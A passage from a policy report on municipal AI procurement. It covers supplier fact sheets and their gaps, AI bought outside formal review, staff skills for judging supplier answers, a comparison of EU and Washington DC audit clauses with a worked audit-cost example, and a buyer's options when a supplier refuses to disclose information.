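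The interviewees described some open suppliers, including a drone company whose candour about its product's limits helped a city avoid using the drones in conditions where they were inaccurate. But they more often described refusals. Suppliers cited intellectual property as a reason not to answer basic questions or complete fact sheets. Three employees had asked for accuracy figures by demographic group, and the suppliers refused. Three others said that suppliers would not let their city opt out of having its data used for training.

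These accounts do not give a refusal rate. The researchers found participants through personal introductions, and large cities are over-represented. Small cities probably have less bargaining power than the ones in the study. The interviews took place just as GovAI was publishing its first templates, so suppliers may have grown more used to such requests since then.

Kuehnert and colleagues examined what suppliers disclose when they cooperate, scoring 39 completed fact sheets on a three-point transparency scale devised by the Center for Democracy & Technology. Sixteen sheets received the top score for their description of intended use. Twenty-two received the lowest score for training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one contained no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. No supplier reported a test on a public data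 set, which would have let a city compare products.

The researchers also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies to find out why. Suppliers often treated the sheet as an advertisement, partly because GovAI publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry. Several feared that public records laws would reveal technical details to competitors. Companies that build on models such as GPT-4 often could not describe the training data because the model's developer had not disclosed it to them. A contractual duty to keep the sheet accurate, like the one in Washington, DC, would deter false answers, but a supplier could still comply by giving vague ones.

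The fact sheet was more useful as the start of a conversation. A privacy specialist recalled a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it did not expect a "gotcha". Agencies can follow up in the same way. If a supplier writes that it manages bias through "mandatory human review", the agency can ask who the reviewers are, how many cases they see and how often they change the result. GovAI mainly checks whether sheets are complete, so each city has to judge the answers itself.

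### Purchases that skip the review

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities mostly acquire AI outside the formal competitions that reformers try to improve. Their study covers seven cities, so it describes common practice but does not measure the share of AI acquired this way. The table shows the main routes they describe.

| Route | What the city may skip | Example or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchases | Competition and contract negotiation | Staff pay for an AI subscription with a city purchasing card |
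| Free tools and donations | Any purchasing record | An employee used a transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information |
| Joining another government's contract | Negotiation of new terms | The city inherits a contract without AI clauses |
| AI added to existing software | A new buying decision | A supplier switches on an assistant in an office program the city already uses |

Spending limits work badly for AI, though they make sense for ordinary goods, where a cheap purchase is usually low risk. A free transcription tool can record a confidential meeting as easily as an expensive one. One interviewee's city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another city, an IT director had little way of knowing what departments bought below the limit.

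AI added to existing software is the hardest case, because the city signed its contract before the feature existed. Six of the 19 employees described trouble switching off AI features in software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom over discomfort with its AI note-taker, but few cities could drop their main office software for the same reason. At the next renewal, cities can require suppliers to keep new AI features off until an administrator approves them.

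Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that also covered cheap and free tools. Such a review works best when staff cannot easily avoid it. One city built the review into its online purchasing system, and an employee there was fairly confident of catching any AI product. In cities where departments buy for themselves, reviewers may never hear about a tool.

### Skills for judging the answers

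Some staff did not know what to ask. One city bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier the risk that it might give residents false information. Other staff asked good questions but could not interpret the replies. A privacy manager wondered how her department could tell whether a reported R-squared value, a measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data, was good enough. The templates deliberately leave each city to set such thresholds.

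Cities also disagreed about who should check a system after installation. Four interviewees had evaluated systems themselves, and seven thought that monitoring and audits were the supplier's job. In one of the four cases, the supplier of a gunshot detector gave neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so the city's staff designed their own tests. Leaving the work to suppliers is cheaper, but suppliers have little reason to report bad results.

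The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) warns that many school districts also lack the capacity to check suppliers' claims or negotiate protection against bias, privacy breaches and lock-in. It cites a school security system in Baltimore County that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. A district could have tested the cameras with harmless objects before signing, without any knowledge of machine learning.

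### The right to audit in two contracts

An audit clause lets a buyer check what a fact sheet leaves vague. The table compares the clause in the EU's high-risk version with the one in the Washington, DC, addendum.

| | EU high-risk clauses | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer may examine | Information, the risk management system, staff and the supplier's premises | "Any relevant work processes, services, or documents" |
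| How often | Once a calendar year, or after a substantial modification | No limit |
| Who pays | Buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee to the supplier, but no fee if the audit finds a failure | Supplier gives access at no extra cost |
| Subcontractors | Not mentioned in the audit clause | Covers "any relevant subcontractors" |
| Publishing results | Buyer may publish the conclusions | Not mentioned in the audit clause |

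The District's version looks stronger because it is cheaper, has no annual limit and includes subcontractors. But the audit right applies to a model developer only through a flow-down term, which a small contractor may not be able to get.

The EU clauses are more practical in other ways, such as spelling out staff interviews and site visits, which a supplier might otherwise dispute. But their definition of a substantial modification depends partly on the supplier's own earlier assessment of the system. A supplier that listed frequent updates as planned changes could argue that none of them allows an extra audit.

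Neither audit clause expressly lets the buyer run its own tests on the model. Other clauses require the EU supplier to test the system in the buyer's environment on request and the District's contractor to provide a way to monitor accuracy. A buyer should add a test account and a copy of the logs to its list of audit materials.

Suppose a city pays $100,000 a year for software that sorts permit applications, and the supplier claims 90% accuracy. Staff could check the claim on 400 past applications, which would measure accuracy to within about three percentage points. At ten minutes per application and $50 an hour, this would cost about $3,300. A full audit might also need an outside specialist for 200 hours at $200 an hour, or $40,000. Under the EU clauses, the supplier could also charge a fee, perhaps $7,500 for 50 hours. The total would be about $50,800, or about half the yearly price of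 the software.

Few small cities would pay about $51,000 for an audit every year. Ten cities that use the same product could share one for about $5,100 each, and the right to publish the conclusions under the EU clauses makes sharing easier. Cities that use the District's wording should add permission to share results with other public buyers. Each city would still need to test its own set-up, since a system that sorts applications well in one city may do badly with another's forms.

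### When the supplier refuses

When a supplier refuses to disclose information, a buyer has the most influence if it has not yet signed the contract. In the Johnson study, a supplier told an IT director, given the pseudonym Rebecca, that its performance figures were "proprietary". Her city's policy did not accept that answer, and she declined to buy. Staff elsewhere who ran AI reviews but lacked the authority to stop a purchase saw some deals go ahead after similar refusals.

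The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands for transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A city that cannot get a developer's training data may still get test access, incident reports and the right to publish its own results. It would learn more from these than from the training data about how the product performs on its own cases.

A supplier that refuses an audit under the EU clauses is automatically in default if it does not comply within a reasonable period. The buyer can then usually seek damages or end the contract, depending on national law. In Washington, DC, the refusal is a material breach, and the contracting officer can also order the contractor to stop using the AI system immediately. Under either document, the buyer would need to take legal action to force the supplier to open its files, and ending the contract would leave the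 permit office without its software.

A smaller penalty is easier to use. The city could hold back 10% of each payment until the supplier cooperates, or about $833 a month on this contract. That may persuade a small software company, but it will not worry a large developer. The city can run the 400-application test without the supplier's cooperation if it keeps its own copies of past applications and the decisions its staff made on them.
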